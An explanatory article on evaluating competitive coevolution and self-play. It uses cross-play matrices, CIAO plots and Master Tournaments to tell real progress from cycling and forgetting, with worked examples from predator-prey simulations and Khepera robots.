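# Cross-play matrices and checkpoint tournaments for detecting strategy cycling

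## Why beating the current opponent does not show improvement

A checkpoint tournament tests whether an agent that learns by competing is getting better. The experimenter saves frozen copies of the agent (checkpoints) at many points in training, plays them against each other and records the results in a table called the cross-play matrix. The table helps distinguish real improvement from forgetting and cycling. Forgetting means the agent loses the ability to beat an opponent that an earlier checkpoint could beat. Cycling means it keeps returning to similar strategies in a similar order, because each beats the one before it. Cliff and Miller published early comparisons of this kind in 1995, using simulated pursuers and evaders. Researchers have since made them for robots, StarCraft II, Go and language models.

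Two related families of training methods, self-play and competitive coevolution, need such a test. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In competitive coevolution, which comes from evolutionary computation, a program keeps a population of candidate agents, scores each one by its contests with other evolving agents, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. The opponents may belong to the same population or to a second one, as when predators evolve against prey. The best-scoring individual of a generation is its champion, and coevolution studies usually use the saved champion as the checkpoint.

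Both methods spare the designer from writing a scoring rule or collecting opponents of the right strength, since the opposition can get stronger as the learner does. Zhang and colleagues credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. But the designer loses an outside measure of progress. Because the opponent keeps changing, the agent's results can't be compared from day to day the way a sorting program's results on a fixed list of test cases can.

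### The Red Queen effect

Suppose strength is a single number and the chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength between two players. At time t, the learner has strength a(t), its opponent has strength b(t), and the learner's score is an increasing function of a(t) − b(t). The score stays the same if both gain ten points of strength, both lose ten, or neither changes. A rising score could come from a better learner or a worse opponent. Self-play against the latest copy is the extreme case because the expected score in a symmetric game is always one half, regardless of what the agent has learned.

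The Red Queen effect takes its name from biology. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen found that a group of species is about as likely to die out after a long existence as after a short one. His explanation, which Miconi recounts in *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), was that species adapt to each other, so rivals erode any advantage a species gains. Like the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, a species must run to stay in place. For learning agents, the effect means that scores against current opponents can stay level while both sides change a great deal.

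Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis leaves room for long-term improvement, although its name may suggest stagnation. Miconi points out that by "staying in place" Van Valen meant staying alive. Dawkins and Krebs built their idea of an evolutionary arms race on the possibility of such improvement. Modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators were at catching Eocene prey, yet they might slaughter Eocene prey if the two could meet.

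Agents from distant generations cannot meet in nature, but they can in a simulation, because the experimenter can reload an old agent, as Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) observe in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*. They call graphs of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless", since each point on the curve comes from a different set of opponents. That is slightly too strong, because a win rate that drops to zero and stays there does show that one side has outgrown the other. The literature calls this disengagement. If every member of a population loses every contest, selection cannot favor any of them. A score that stays near the middle is harder to interpret. It could come from steady improvement on both sides, from cycling, or from drift, which is change in strategy that no selection or learning pressure directs.

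### The cross-play matrix

Number the checkpoints of a run from 1 to n in order of training. The cross-play matrix is the n-by-n table whose cell (i, j) holds the result of checkpoint i against checkpoint j, here the share of games that i wins, with a draw counting as half a win. Row i is the record of one agent against every opponent. Column j lists how every agent fared against one opponent. (In research on cooperative agents, "cross-play" also names a test in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs as partners.)

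*A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* (Bader-Natal and Pollack) states that two cells in such a table are comparable only if one of the two sides is the same in both. Cells in the same column have different agents but the same opponent, so they allow a fair comparison of agents. Both sides change along the main diagonal, from (1, 1) to (n, n). A graph of scores against contemporaries plots that diagonal, which is why it is a poor measure of progress even though it shows the Red Queen effect clearly.

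For a single learner the table has a symmetry. Zhang and colleagues define it, under the name "evaluation matrix", for symmetric two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If u(i, j) is the payoff to i against j, then u(i, j) = −u(j, i). With payoffs of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the share of games won is w(i, j) = (1 + u(i, j)) / 2, and it follows that

w(i, j) + w(j, i) = 1.

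Every entry on the diagonal is one half, and each entry above it is one minus the matching entry below. A matrix for six checkpoints therefore has 36 cells but holds the results of only 15 pairings. In Go, for instance, Black moves first, so each pair of checkpoints has to play equally often with either colour for the matching entries to sum to one.

A matrix of two populations has no such symmetry. If the rows are predators and the columns are prey, cell (2, 5) holds the result of predator 2 against prey 5, and cell (5, 2) holds that of predator 5 against prey 2. These contests involve four different animals, so the two results can sum to anything between 0 and 2. The diagonal cells hold contests between contemporaries and need not equal one half. Each triangle holds information that the other lacks. Predators meet the ancestors of their current prey below the diagonal and the descendants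 above it. Cliff and Miller's triangular CIAO plot displays the half below the diagonal.

The usual table includes only each generation's champion, so it requires g² pairings for g generations. Bader-Natal and Pollack object that the result then depends on how the experimenter defines "best", and that the champions may be unlike the rest of their population. They instead average the results of all members against all members, which takes g² × |C| × |T| contests for populations of sizes |C| and |T|. The two tables can lead to opposite conclusions. The slides for their later talk, *Towards Metrics and Visualizations Sensitive to Coevolutionary Failures* (2005), include an example that looks like success in the table of champions and like failure in the table of whole populations. Keeping only every k-th generation divides the number of contests in either table by k², but it also carries a risk,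 which a small example illustrates.

### Six checkpoints of rock-paper-scissors

A set of strategies is intransitive if A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. (Zhang and colleagues also include cases where A and C tie.) Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example. Cartlidge and Bullock describe what happens when two populations evolve to play it. When one population leans towards paper, scissors does better in the other. A shift towards scissors then favours rock, and a shift towards rock favours paper again. Selection keeps favouring offspring that do better against the current opposition, but neither population improves overall.

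Take a single learner whose six checkpoints play rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, each of them without exception. The matrix, with scores for the row player, is this:

| | 1 (rock) | 2 (paper) | 3 (scissors) | 4 (rock) | 5 (paper) | 6 (scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rock) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (paper) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 (scissors) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
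| 4 (rock) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (paper) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 (scissors) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each checkpoint beats its predecessor every time (a score of 1), loses every time to the checkpoint two steps back (0) and ties with the one three steps back (0.5). These scores repeat in the same order for older checkpoints, so equal values lie along diagonals of the matrix and the pattern repeats every three diagonals. Checkpoint 6 scores 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 1 against checkpoints 1 to 5, an average of 0.5.

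Now suppose that the learner had really improved, each checkpoint beating all earlier ones:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

And suppose, in a third run, that it improved up to checkpoint 5 and then forgot something. Checkpoint 6 beats checkpoints 3 to 5 and loses to 1 and 2, although it plays unlike any of them:

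| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three tables have the same main diagonal and the same line of cells just below it, where each checkpoint plays its predecessor. An experimenter who looked only at those cells would see three equally successful runs. Bader-Natal and Pollack make the same point with three tables of their own, for runs that differ drastically but have identical scores against contemporaries.

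The earliest sign of cycling is in cell (3, 1), two steps below the diagonal, which is 0 in the cycling run and 1 in the other two. The tie in cell (4, 1) is further evidence, as are the identical rows 1 and 4, because a strategy that returns gets the same results as before against every opponent. Identical rows are strong evidence of a return only if the opponents are varied enough, since two quite different agents can have the same results against a handful of weak ones. Forgetting differs from steady improvement only in cells (6, 1) and (6, 2), at the far left of the last row, and in their mirror images. A match between the last checkpoint and the first is not enough to identify forgetting, because checkpoint 6 also loses that match in the cycling run. Of the two cells in the last row, only (6, 2) distinguishes forgetting from cycling, because checkpoint 6 wins that match in the cycling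 run and loses it after forgetting.

Average scores hide most of this. The last checkpoint's mean score against its ancestors is 0.5 in the cycling run and 0.6 in the forgetting run, and with noisy data nobody could tell the runs apart by their means. Bader-Natal and Pollack similarly say that averaging each generation's results obscures intransitive cycling in particular.

The spacing of the checkpoints also matters. If the experimenter had saved only checkpoints 1 and 4 of the cycling run, they would draw and the learner would seem to have stalled. With only checkpoints 1, 3 and 5, 3 would lose to 1 and 5 would lose to 3, so the learner would seem to be getting worse.

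Intransitivity is a property of a set of strategies, while cycling is a property of the path that training takes through them. The forgetting run contains a circle of wins, since 6 beats 3, 3 beats 1 and 1 beats 6, but the learner never went round it. With two populations, the circle alternates between them. Miconi gives the smallest case: A1 beats B1, B2 beats A1, A2 beats B2, and B1 beats A2, so the second population can return to its old strategy and win.

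A learner can also decline while beating its immediate predecessor at every step. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, devised number games with an external measure of quality, so that a player's results can be compared with how good it is. In an intransitive variant that Bader-Natal and Pollack use, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players are compared in the position where their numbers are closer, and the higher number wins. Suppose a learner moves from (4, 5) to (1, 6) and then to (2, 4). The pair (1, 6) beats (4, 5) because the second numbers are closer and 6 exceeds 5. The pair (2, 4) beats (1, 6) because the first numbers are closer and 2 exceeds 1. Yet (2, 4) is lower than (4, 5) in both numbers and would lose to it.

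### Local, historical and global progress

Calling an agent "better" therefore requires specifying a list of opponents. *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (Miconi, 2009) attributes much of the confusion in the field to using "progress" for three different things. Local progress means that new agents do better than their ancestors against the current opponents. Historical progress means that they do better against the opponents the run has met so far, and global progress means that they do better against all possible opponents. Each definition compares two agents by their results against the same opponents. An agent can make historical progress without beating its own parent, provided that it does better than its parent against the opponents met so far.

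In the matrix this means choosing two rows and averaging them over the same columns. Take checkpoints 5 and 6 of the three runs, with checkpoint 5 as the current opponent and checkpoints 1 to 5 as the historical list (a checkpoint scores 0.5 against itself):

| Run | Against checkpoint 5: from 5 to 6 | Against checkpoints 1 to 5: from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.5 |
| Steady improvement | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
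| Forgetting | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 to 0.6 |

Every run makes perfect local progress, as one would expect, because selection and training act on it directly. Only one run makes historical progress.

Whether a new agent counts as better depends on how the records are compared, as well as on which opponents are included. The table uses the average score. A stricter criterion, Pareto dominance, requires the new agent to do at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Checkpoint 6 of the forgetting run neither dominates checkpoint 5 nor is dominated by it, since it does better against one opponent and worse against two. Miconi notes that such stalemates are common, which limits the criterion's use. Average scores can always be compared, but they can hide weaknesses against particular opponents. Against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, a player that always chooses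 scissors averages 0.5, and so does one that chooses uniformly at random. Yet an opponent that always plays rock beats the scissors player every time, while no opponent can expect more than half the points against the random player.

Losing one match does not prove decline either. Miconi imagines an agent A that beats everyone except Z, an agent that beats only A. Few people would want training to end at Z. The two losses in the forgetting run matter if enough opponents outside the run resemble checkpoints 1 and 2, which the matrix does not show.

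Experimenters can largely enforce historical progress by training the learner against an archive of past champions (a hall of fame). Its current opponents then include its past ones, so local and historical progress become nearly the same thing. Whether global progress follows is disputed. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) concedes that there is no guarantee but expects it as a form of generalisation, because an agent that must beat more and more old opponents should come to rely on strategies that also work against new ones. Miconi is more pessimistic. He accepts that historical progress must become global progress once the archive holds most of the possible opponents, but argues that no interesting game can reach that point. He also cites a proof by Sevan Ficici that even a perfect arms race can lead away from the best strategy in the meantime. The generalisation argument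 seems reasonable for a varied archive and weak for a narrow one. Either way, results against the archive cannot show global progress. In his 2009 paper, Miconi compares using past opponents to prove it with testing a model on its own training data.

Evidence of improvement has to come from results against opponents that had no part in the training. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* recommends using champions from independent runs, and accepts results against later generations of the same run as an indication. Later generations are useful when there are two populations, because the predators of generation 50 have never met the prey of generation 100. They add nothing for a single learner in a symmetric game, since every cell above the diagonal of the cross-play matrix is one minus a cell below it. The experimenter then needs outside opponents, and can take them from other runs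 or train an adversary against the frozen agent. The adversary's winnings give a lower limit on the agent's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could win from it beyond the value of the game.

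## Pursuers and evaders: the first plots of champions against their opponents' ancestors

In the mid-1990s Dave Cliff, a computer scientist, and Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, were evolving simulated animals that chase and flee. A single run of a few hundred generations could take days or weeks, and they could not tell from a graph of fitness whether the animals were improving. In *Tracking the Red Queen*, presented at a conference on artificial life in Granada in June 1995, Cliff and Miller (1995) proposed several ways of looking back over a finished run, including the CIAO plot, short for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". In *Visualising Co-evolution with CIAO Plots* (2006), they called the plot "something of a de facto standard" in research on artificial coevolution, where others had applied it to robots, game-playing strategies and turn-taking.

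### The simulation and its fitness curves

The simulation had separate populations of 100 pursuers and 100 evaders. Each animal's genotype was a string of about 1,600 bits that specified both its senses and its controller, so evolution could change where an animal looked as well as how it reacted. The controller was a recurrent neural network, whose units feed signals back to one another, so an animal's movements could depend on what it had sensed a moment earlier as well as on what it was sensing now. *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) quotes a companion paper from 1996 in which Cliff and Miller report that pursuers usually evolved eyes on the front of the body, like cheetahs, while evaders' eyes pointed sideways or even backwards, like gazelles'. These eye positions suggest that selection was working, but they are not evidence that the animals of generation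 700 were any better than those of generation 300.

Each animal's fitness depended on its performance against a single opponent, the champion of the other population's previous generation. This required 200 evaluations per generation, or 140,000 over a run of 700 generations. If every pursuer had met every evader, the run would have needed 10,000 evaluations per generation and 7 million in all, fifty times as many.

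The saving had two drawbacks. Selection reached back only one generation, so a pursuer of generation 60 got no credit for being able to catch the evaders of generation 50. If catching them took a different skill from catching the current champion, that skill persisted only through inheritance, and mutation could erode it. The fitness scores also depended heavily on one animal, so an unusual champion could raise or lower the scores of all 100 opponents in the next generation, even if nothing else had changed.

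Over the 700 generations, the pursuers' fitness stalled and the evaders' fell to about 70% of its starting level. These trends don't show that the pursuers stopped learning or that the evaders got worse. In the simple model of the Red Queen effect, the evaders' score falls by the same amount whether the pursuers gain 30 points of strength and the evaders gain 10, or the pursuers gain nothing and the evaders lose 20. The starting level is also a poor reference point, because the first pursuers had random genotypes and were probably easy to escape. Some decline would be expected if the pursuers learned anything at all.

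The pursuers' flat curve is inconclusive. If one side's gain had been exactly the other's loss, the pursuers' score would have risen as the evaders' fell, so the scoring evidently did not work that way. Nolfi and Floreano note that in the 1996 paper pursuers earned fitness for approaching an evader as well as for catching it. Pursuers scored this way can gain on one component while losing on the other, and their total can stay level.

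### How to construct a CIAO plot

The plot replaces the changing opponent with a fixed list of old ones. Cliff and Miller give the recipe for two populations, A and B, in their 2006 paper. For a plot of the pursuers (A) against the evaders (B), it runs as follows:

1. Save the champion of each population in every generation, from 0 to the last generation, G.
2. After the run, take the pursuer champion of generation G and play it against the evader champions of generations 0 to G. Record the pursuer's score in each contest.
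3. Do the same with the pursuer champion of generation G − 1 against evaders 0 to G − 1, and so on back to pursuer 0, which meets only evader 0.
4. Stack these rows, each one cell shorter than the last, into a triangle, and shade each cell by its score, with darker shades for higher scores.

Six generations give a triangle of 21 cells, and 700 give one of 245,350. A second plot swaps the populations to show how the evaders did against earlier pursuers. Together, the two triangles contain every pairing of a pursuer champion with an evader champion. The later Master Tournament displays the same pairings in one square.

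The triangle's long edge is the main diagonal of the cross-play matrix, and along any line parallel to it, the two champions in each cell are the same number of generations apart. The line next to the edge pairs each champion with the opposing champion of the previous generation, and Cliff and Miller's selection depended on these contests. A graph of the champions' fitness in this simulation therefore shows the same results as that line, apart from any randomness in the contests, and the rest of the triangle contains results that the graph doesn't show.

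The method suits systems in which whole generations replace one another and individuals compete one-on-one for an explicit score. Cliff and Miller say it would need changes for systems with implicit fitness and for steady-state systems, which replace a few individuals at a time and so have no clear sequence of generations.

The way a plot is shaded affects what a reader can conclude from it. The 2006 recipe suggests scaling over the whole plot, with the highest score black and the lowest white. The alternative is to scale each row by its own highest and lowest scores. Suppose pursuer 100 scores 10, 20 and 30 against three old evaders, and pursuer 200 scores 70, 80 and 90 against the same three. Row-wise shading makes the two rows look identical, each running from white through mid-grey to black, whereas whole-plot shading makes the first row light and the second dark.

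Row-wise shading shows which ancestors a given champion scores worst against, since even a weak champion's row gets the full range of greys. But cells in the same column can't be compared. A reader who wants to know whether later champions are better needs whole-plot shading, though a few extreme scores can then squeeze all the others into a narrow band of grey.

### The two ideal patterns

Cliff and Miller drew two idealised plots to show what an experimenter might look for. One shows cycling, which they call intransitive dominance cycling. In the 2006 version, the current champions score highly against opponents from 3, 8 and 13 generations ago and less well against those in between. The opponents repeat their strategies every five generations, so the plot has parallel dark stripes, like the repeating diagonals of the rock-paper-scissors matrix.

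The other drawing represents limited evolutionary memory, a form of forgetting. The current champions do well against opponents from three, four and five generations ago but much worse against more distant ones, so the plot has a single dark band near the long edge and is pale beyond it. A population selected only against the last opposing champion could easily produce this pattern, since nothing rewards it for keeping older skills.

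Continuous progress would look different from both. Cartlidge and Bullock describe it as an even gradation of shade, in which each champion beats its ancestral opponents and wins by more the older they are. The three patterns compare as follows:

| Pattern | 3 generations ago | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling every five generations | dark | pale | dark | pale | dark |
| Limited evolutionary memory | dark | dark | pale | pale | pale |
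| Continuous progress | light grey | grey | dark grey | darker | darkest |

The caption under the two idealised drawings in the 1995 paper seems to have its labels swapped, because it contradicts the paper's own text. In that text and in the 2006 paper's caption, stripes mean cycling and one band near the edge means limited memory.

### What the 1995 plots showed

The plots of the real run matched neither drawing. They did show that the champions improved between about generations 220 and 300, doing better against opponents from earlier generations. The fitness curves could not show this.

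Checking such a claim in a triangular plot requires comparing rows 220 and 300 over the columns they share, opponents 0 to 220. The other 80 columns in row 300 are for opponents that the earlier champion never met.

An improvement over the shared columns is historical progress, and *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) classes the CIAO plot as a measure of historical progress. The improvement covers only about 80 of the 700 generations and is not evidence of global progress, but it is enough to reject the simplest reading of the fitness curves, that nothing useful happened after the start.

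The lack of regular stripes is weaker evidence because it only counts against cycles with a steady period, and a population can also return to old strategies at irregular intervals. Cliff and Miller admit that plots of real data tend to be noisier and harder to interpret than their drawings. Many later plots have irregular "tartan" blocks, and researchers have since studied what these blocks mean.

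### Maps of genetic distance

For their second record of the run, Cliff and Miller compared the champions' genotypes instead of their contest results. They used a genetic distance map, a table in which cell (i, j) gives the distance between the champions of generations i and j of the same population. For bit strings, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Two unrelated random strings of 1,600 bits differ in about 800 positions, with a standard deviation of 20. Champions from nearby generations share most of their ancestry and differ in far fewer.

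If a population keeps moving away from its past, genetic distances on the map increase steadily away from the main diagonal. A sudden genetic change produces a sharp boundary between two blocks, and a return to an earlier genotype produces a patch of small distances far from the diagonal. For example, if champion 300 differs from champion 200 in 400 positions but from champion 100 in only 50, the population has almost certainly returned to something like its genotype of generation 100, perhaps because a few members of the old lineage survived.

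Such a map takes little computation, since comparing two strings requires no simulation. It also helps to interpret the CIAO plot. Stripes in the plot, together with returns to similar genotypes at the same intervals, would be strong evidence of cycling. If a champion's results change abruptly between successive opponents with nearly identical genotypes, a small genetic change has had a large effect on behaviour.

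The inference is less reliable in the other direction. Different genotypes can produce the same behaviour, and bits that have no effect on behaviour drift freely. A population could therefore return to an old strategy many times while its genetic distance from the past kept growing. That growing distance does not imply improvement either, because drift alone can cause it.

The recurrence plot, a later relative of these maps, marks every pair of times at which a system was in nearly the same state. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) applies it to simulated markets in which traders adapt to each other. In one experiment the market stayed close to any given state for about 7.25 hours and then never returned to it. Longer sessions of 1,500 simulated days did contain cycles, one of which took more than 1,000 days. Likewise, a map or plot of 700 generations can rule out a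 return within that time, but a cycle of 1,000 generations would look like continual change.

### The cost of the contests, and the risk of skipping generations

The pursuers' and evaders' plots together require 700², or 490,000, different contests, while the run itself took 140,000 evaluations. If a contest takes about as much computing as an evaluation, the plots take about 3.5 times as much computing as the run. Plotting a week-long run would then take about three and a half more weeks.

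The longer the run, the more computation the analysis takes relative to it. With N individuals in each population and G generations, the run takes 2NG evaluations and the analysis takes G² contests, which is G/(2N) times as many. For populations of 100, the two are equal at 200 generations. If contests have a random element, playing each pair ten times to get a stable average multiplies the number of contests in the analysis by ten.

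Using only every tenth champion reduces the number of contests to 70² = 4,900, 1% of the full number. But it also limits the age gaps to multiples of 10 generations, so a short cycle can disappear or appear to have a different length. Engineers call this effect aliasing, and it is also why a wheel on film can seem to turn slowly backwards.

The five-generation cycle of the ideal drawing would vanish, because ten generations are exactly two cycles. If the cycle lasts nine generations, an age gap of ten is one generation more than a full cycle, a gap of twenty is two generations more than two full cycles, and the pattern repeats only at a gap of ninety. The plot then has stripes that suggest a cycle of 90 generations, ten times the real length. An eleven-generation cycle looks like one of 110 generations, with its strategies in reverse order. A cycle of T generations sampled every k generations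 appears to last kT/|k − T| generations when T is close to k. A cycle has to last more than two sampling intervals, here more than 20 generations, for the plot to show its true length.

One safeguard is to combine a sparse plot of the whole run with a few dense ones. A complete analysis of a window of 50 consecutive generations takes 2,500 contests. Five such windows and the sparse plot need at most 17,400 contests, about 12% of the computation used by the run. The windows can show cycles of up to about 25 generations, which would repeat at least once within them, and the sparse plot can show longer ones.

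### Did the animals become more general?

In a footnote to their 1998 paper on predator and prey robots, Nolfi and Floreano write that Cliff and Miller had not provided enough data to determine whether their simulations fell into cycles. They add that Cliff and Miller do not seem to have observed progress towards increasingly general strategies, meaning ones that work against a wide range of opponents. As evidence they quote Cliff and Miller's 1996 paper, which says that coevolution produced good pursuers and good evaders, but that both were "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies".

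The footnote concerns the 1996 paper and does not discuss the 1995 CIAO plots, which are the kind of data it describes as missing. Those plots have no regular stripes, which somewhat weakens the complaint about cycles. They do less to answer the doubt about generality, because animals that were mostly specialists could also have improved over some 80 generations against opponents from the same run. The procedure would also be expected to produce specialists, since it tested every animal against only one opponent, the latest champion.

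Nolfi and Floreano do not treat the two projects as equivalent. Cliff and Miller's fitness function included terms meant to push evolution in a particular direction, and their mapping from genotype to animal was much more complex, with additional parameters that could have affected the outcome. Nolfi and Floreano used a simpler score, in which the predator got 1 for a catch and 0 for an escape, and fixed the design of the bodies and networks in advance.

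## Predator and prey robots: playing every generation against every other

Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi evolved controllers for two small wheeled robots, a predator and a prey. In 1997 they introduced the Master Tournament, which tests whether either side is improving by matching each generation's champion against the opposing champions of every generation. Their experiments produced a detailed case of cycling. They also showed a limit of the tournament, because in one setting the training method with the better tournament results seems to have produced the weaker robots.

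### From the triangle to the square

A run of 100 generations gives a 100-by-100 table of 10,000 contests. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, describe this square as two CIAO triangles joined along the diagonal. The square puts all of predator 40's results in one row. Separate triangles split them between two plots, one for its results against prey 0 to 40 and the other for its results against later prey, which are plotted as scores for the prey.

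The results against future opponents are some evidence of global progress, but the later prey are a biased sample because they descend from prey that survived by escaping predators like predator 40.

Full rows also make averages comparable. In a triangular matrix, champion 10 faces 11 opponents and champion 90 faces 91, but in the full square both face the same 100. Floreano and Nolfi call the average of a full row or column the Master Fitness. If every champion beat all earlier opponents and lost to all later ones, predator 30 would catch about 30 of the 100 prey and predator 90 about 90. The prey's averages would rise in the same way, so both curves can rise together even in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss.

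The average has its own weakness, because it weights each opposing strategy by how many generations used it. Suppose the prey raced around for 70 generations and hid for 30. A predator that catches only racing prey scores 70 and one that catches only hiding prey scores 30, even though each can handle just one strategy.

### The robots and the 1998 experiment

The robots were Kheperas, miniature machines with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect objects within 3 to 4 cm. The predator also had a camera with a 36-degree field of view. The prey had no camera but could drive twice as fast, at up to 160 mm per second. They met in a 47 by 47 cm arena with high white walls. A small neural network connected each robot's sensors to its wheels, and evolution could change only the network's connection strengths and thresholds.

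In their 1998 study, Nolfi and Floreano evolved two populations of 100 individuals for 100 generations in a simulator of these robots. They ran ten replications, each starting from different random genotypes. Each individual played ten contests, one against the opposing champion from each of the ten previous generations. A contest ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 movement updates, equivalent to 50 seconds on the real robots. The 20 best individuals in each population then produced five mutated offspring each.

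Testing against ten opponents made selection depend on more past generations than in Cliff and Miller's simulation, which used one opponent. However, a skill that worked only against prey from 15 generations earlier still added nothing to a predator's score.

Evolution took 200,000 contests (2 populations × 100 individuals × 100 generations × 10 opponents), and the Master Tournament added 10,000, only 5% more.

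### How the authors identified the cycle

The Master Fitness averaged over the ten replications did not rise. In the best replication, it climbed for a while and then dropped suddenly. Such rises and drops came at different generations in different replications, so they cancelled out in the average. A flat average curve could therefore hide large gains and losses in each of the ten runs.

Nolfi and Floreano drew the square they expected from an arms race, with black for a predator's win and white for a prey's. One half is black because predators catch all earlier prey, and the other half is white because prey escape all earlier predators. In the real square, black and white cells were about equally common in the two halves, so predators did no better against earlier prey than against later prey. This is strong evidence against a sustained arms race, but it does not establish cycling, since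 a run whose strategies kept changing without ever returning to earlier ones could produce the same balance.

So the authors watched how the champions behaved. In all ten replications, they report, the predators alternated between two classes of strategy. Some chased the prey. Others tracked it while staying in roughly the same place and attacked only when it came into a favourable position. The prey also alternated between two classes, either staying still or hiding near a wall until a predator came close, or moving fast around the arena while avoiding the predator and the walls. Each of the four pairings has a usual winner:

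| Predator | Prey | Usual winner | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chases | Stays still | Predator | The prey barely moves, and its sensors miss some directions of approach |
| Chases | Moves fast | Prey | The prey has twice the predator's top speed |
| Waits | Moves fast | Predator | The prey comes within reach by itself |
| Waits | Stays still | Prey | Neither approaches the other, and time runs out |

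The rows follow the order of the cycle. In each row, the losing side does better by switching strategies, which leads to the next row. From the last row, the predators do better by chasing again.

In the best replication, the prey's champions adopted fast movement at generation 21, abandoned it at generation 36, and returned to it at generations 58 and 98, so the intervals between adoptions were 37 and 40 generations. The predators' champions began to wait at generation 10, switched to chasing at generation 38, and went back to waiting at generation 57.

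These dates only partly fit the scheme. The prey gave up speed around generation 36, when the predators were waiting, and the predators took up chasing about two generations later, as expected from the table. But the prey had first adopted speed at generation 21, when the predators had already been waiting for 11 generations, and waiting should beat speed. Nolfi and Floreano warn that the real process is less tidy than their scheme. Each class covers many variants, a strategy beats another only with some probability, populations contain a mixture of strategies, and some strategies are easier to rediscover than others. These explanations are reasonable, but the evidence that old strategies return is still stronger than the evidence for what caused each switch. Returns are also easy to find with only two classes per side, because a population that switches twice is by definition back in its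 first class.

Nolfi and Floreano also measured each champion's average speed and average distance from its opponent, over contests with all the opposing champions. This evidence depends less on labels. The prey formed two distinct groups, each with champions from both the early and the later parts of the run. The predators were spread along a continuum between chasing and waiting, so their cycle is less clear-cut. The results in the square also varied mainly with the generation of the prey. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that the prey usually drove the cycle by suddenly changing strategy and forcing the predators to follow.

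*Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, by Floreano and Nolfi, analyzed an earlier simulation with the same kinds of robots, using CIAO plots and maps of genetic distance. Predators from around generation 90 could hardly catch the prey of generations 0–10, 35–50 and 70–80, although their fitness against current opponents was fairly high. By generation 90 the predator had developed a "spider-strategy", in which it backed slowly against a wall and waited for fast prey. The prey of generation 70 turned on the spot and backed away only when attacked, so a predator that waited would have had little chance against it. On the genetic maps, only champions from nearby generations had similar genotypes. If strategies did return in that run, they returned with different genotypes, and a search for repeated genotypes would have missed the cycle.

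### The experiment on real robots

Simulated robots can exploit flaws in the simulator, so the team also evolved controllers on two physical Kheperas, which drew power and exchanged data through cables hung from a rotating bar. *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, by Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, describes a run of 25 generations with 20 individuals per population. Each individual met the opposing population's champions from the last five generations. The 5,000 contests took about 40 hours. Fitness depended on how long the prey avoided capture, whereas the 1998 simulations scored only whether the predator caught it.

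The best predator and the best prey, as measured by Master Fitness, both came from generation 20. At generation 13, the prey moved quickly around the arena, and the predator attacked only when the prey was at a certain distance. By generation 20, the prey spun in place and dodged when the predator came near. If the predator missed, it made a small circle and attacked again, until it happened to hit the prey on a side without sensors.

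The predators then got worse because they had forgotten how to avoid walls. For several generations they had found and approached their prey so quickly that they did not need this ability, and selection no longer preserved it. When the prey went back to following walls fast, predators that missed them crashed into the walls.

The tournament also made the fitness curves easier to interpret. Between generations 9 and 16, the champions' fitness against recent opponents oscillated, but their Master Fitness did not. The authors infer that close interaction between the two sides turned small differences in behaviour into large differences in score.

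In the teaching slides *Competitive and Cooperative Co-Evolution*, Floreano and Mattiussi summarize the real and simulated results together as showing some progress in the Master Tournament, but only in about the first 20 generations. The physical run is weak evidence that progress stopped for good, because it lasted only five more generations and covered a single oscillation. The evidence for a longer stagnation comes from simulation, where robots from after generation 50 could lose to robots born 30 generations earlier. All the real robots' strategies also appeared in simulation, but some simulated strategies never appeared on the real robots, apparently because they were too brittle for the greater noise.

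### Training against a hall of fame

If robots lose old skills because selection stops testing them, an obvious remedy is to keep testing them. Rosin and Belew proposed this in 1997, using an archive of past champions they called the "Hall of Fame". Nolfi and Floreano tried a version that needed no more contests than ordinary coevolution. Each individual still faced ten opponents, but drawn at random from all previous generations instead of the last ten.

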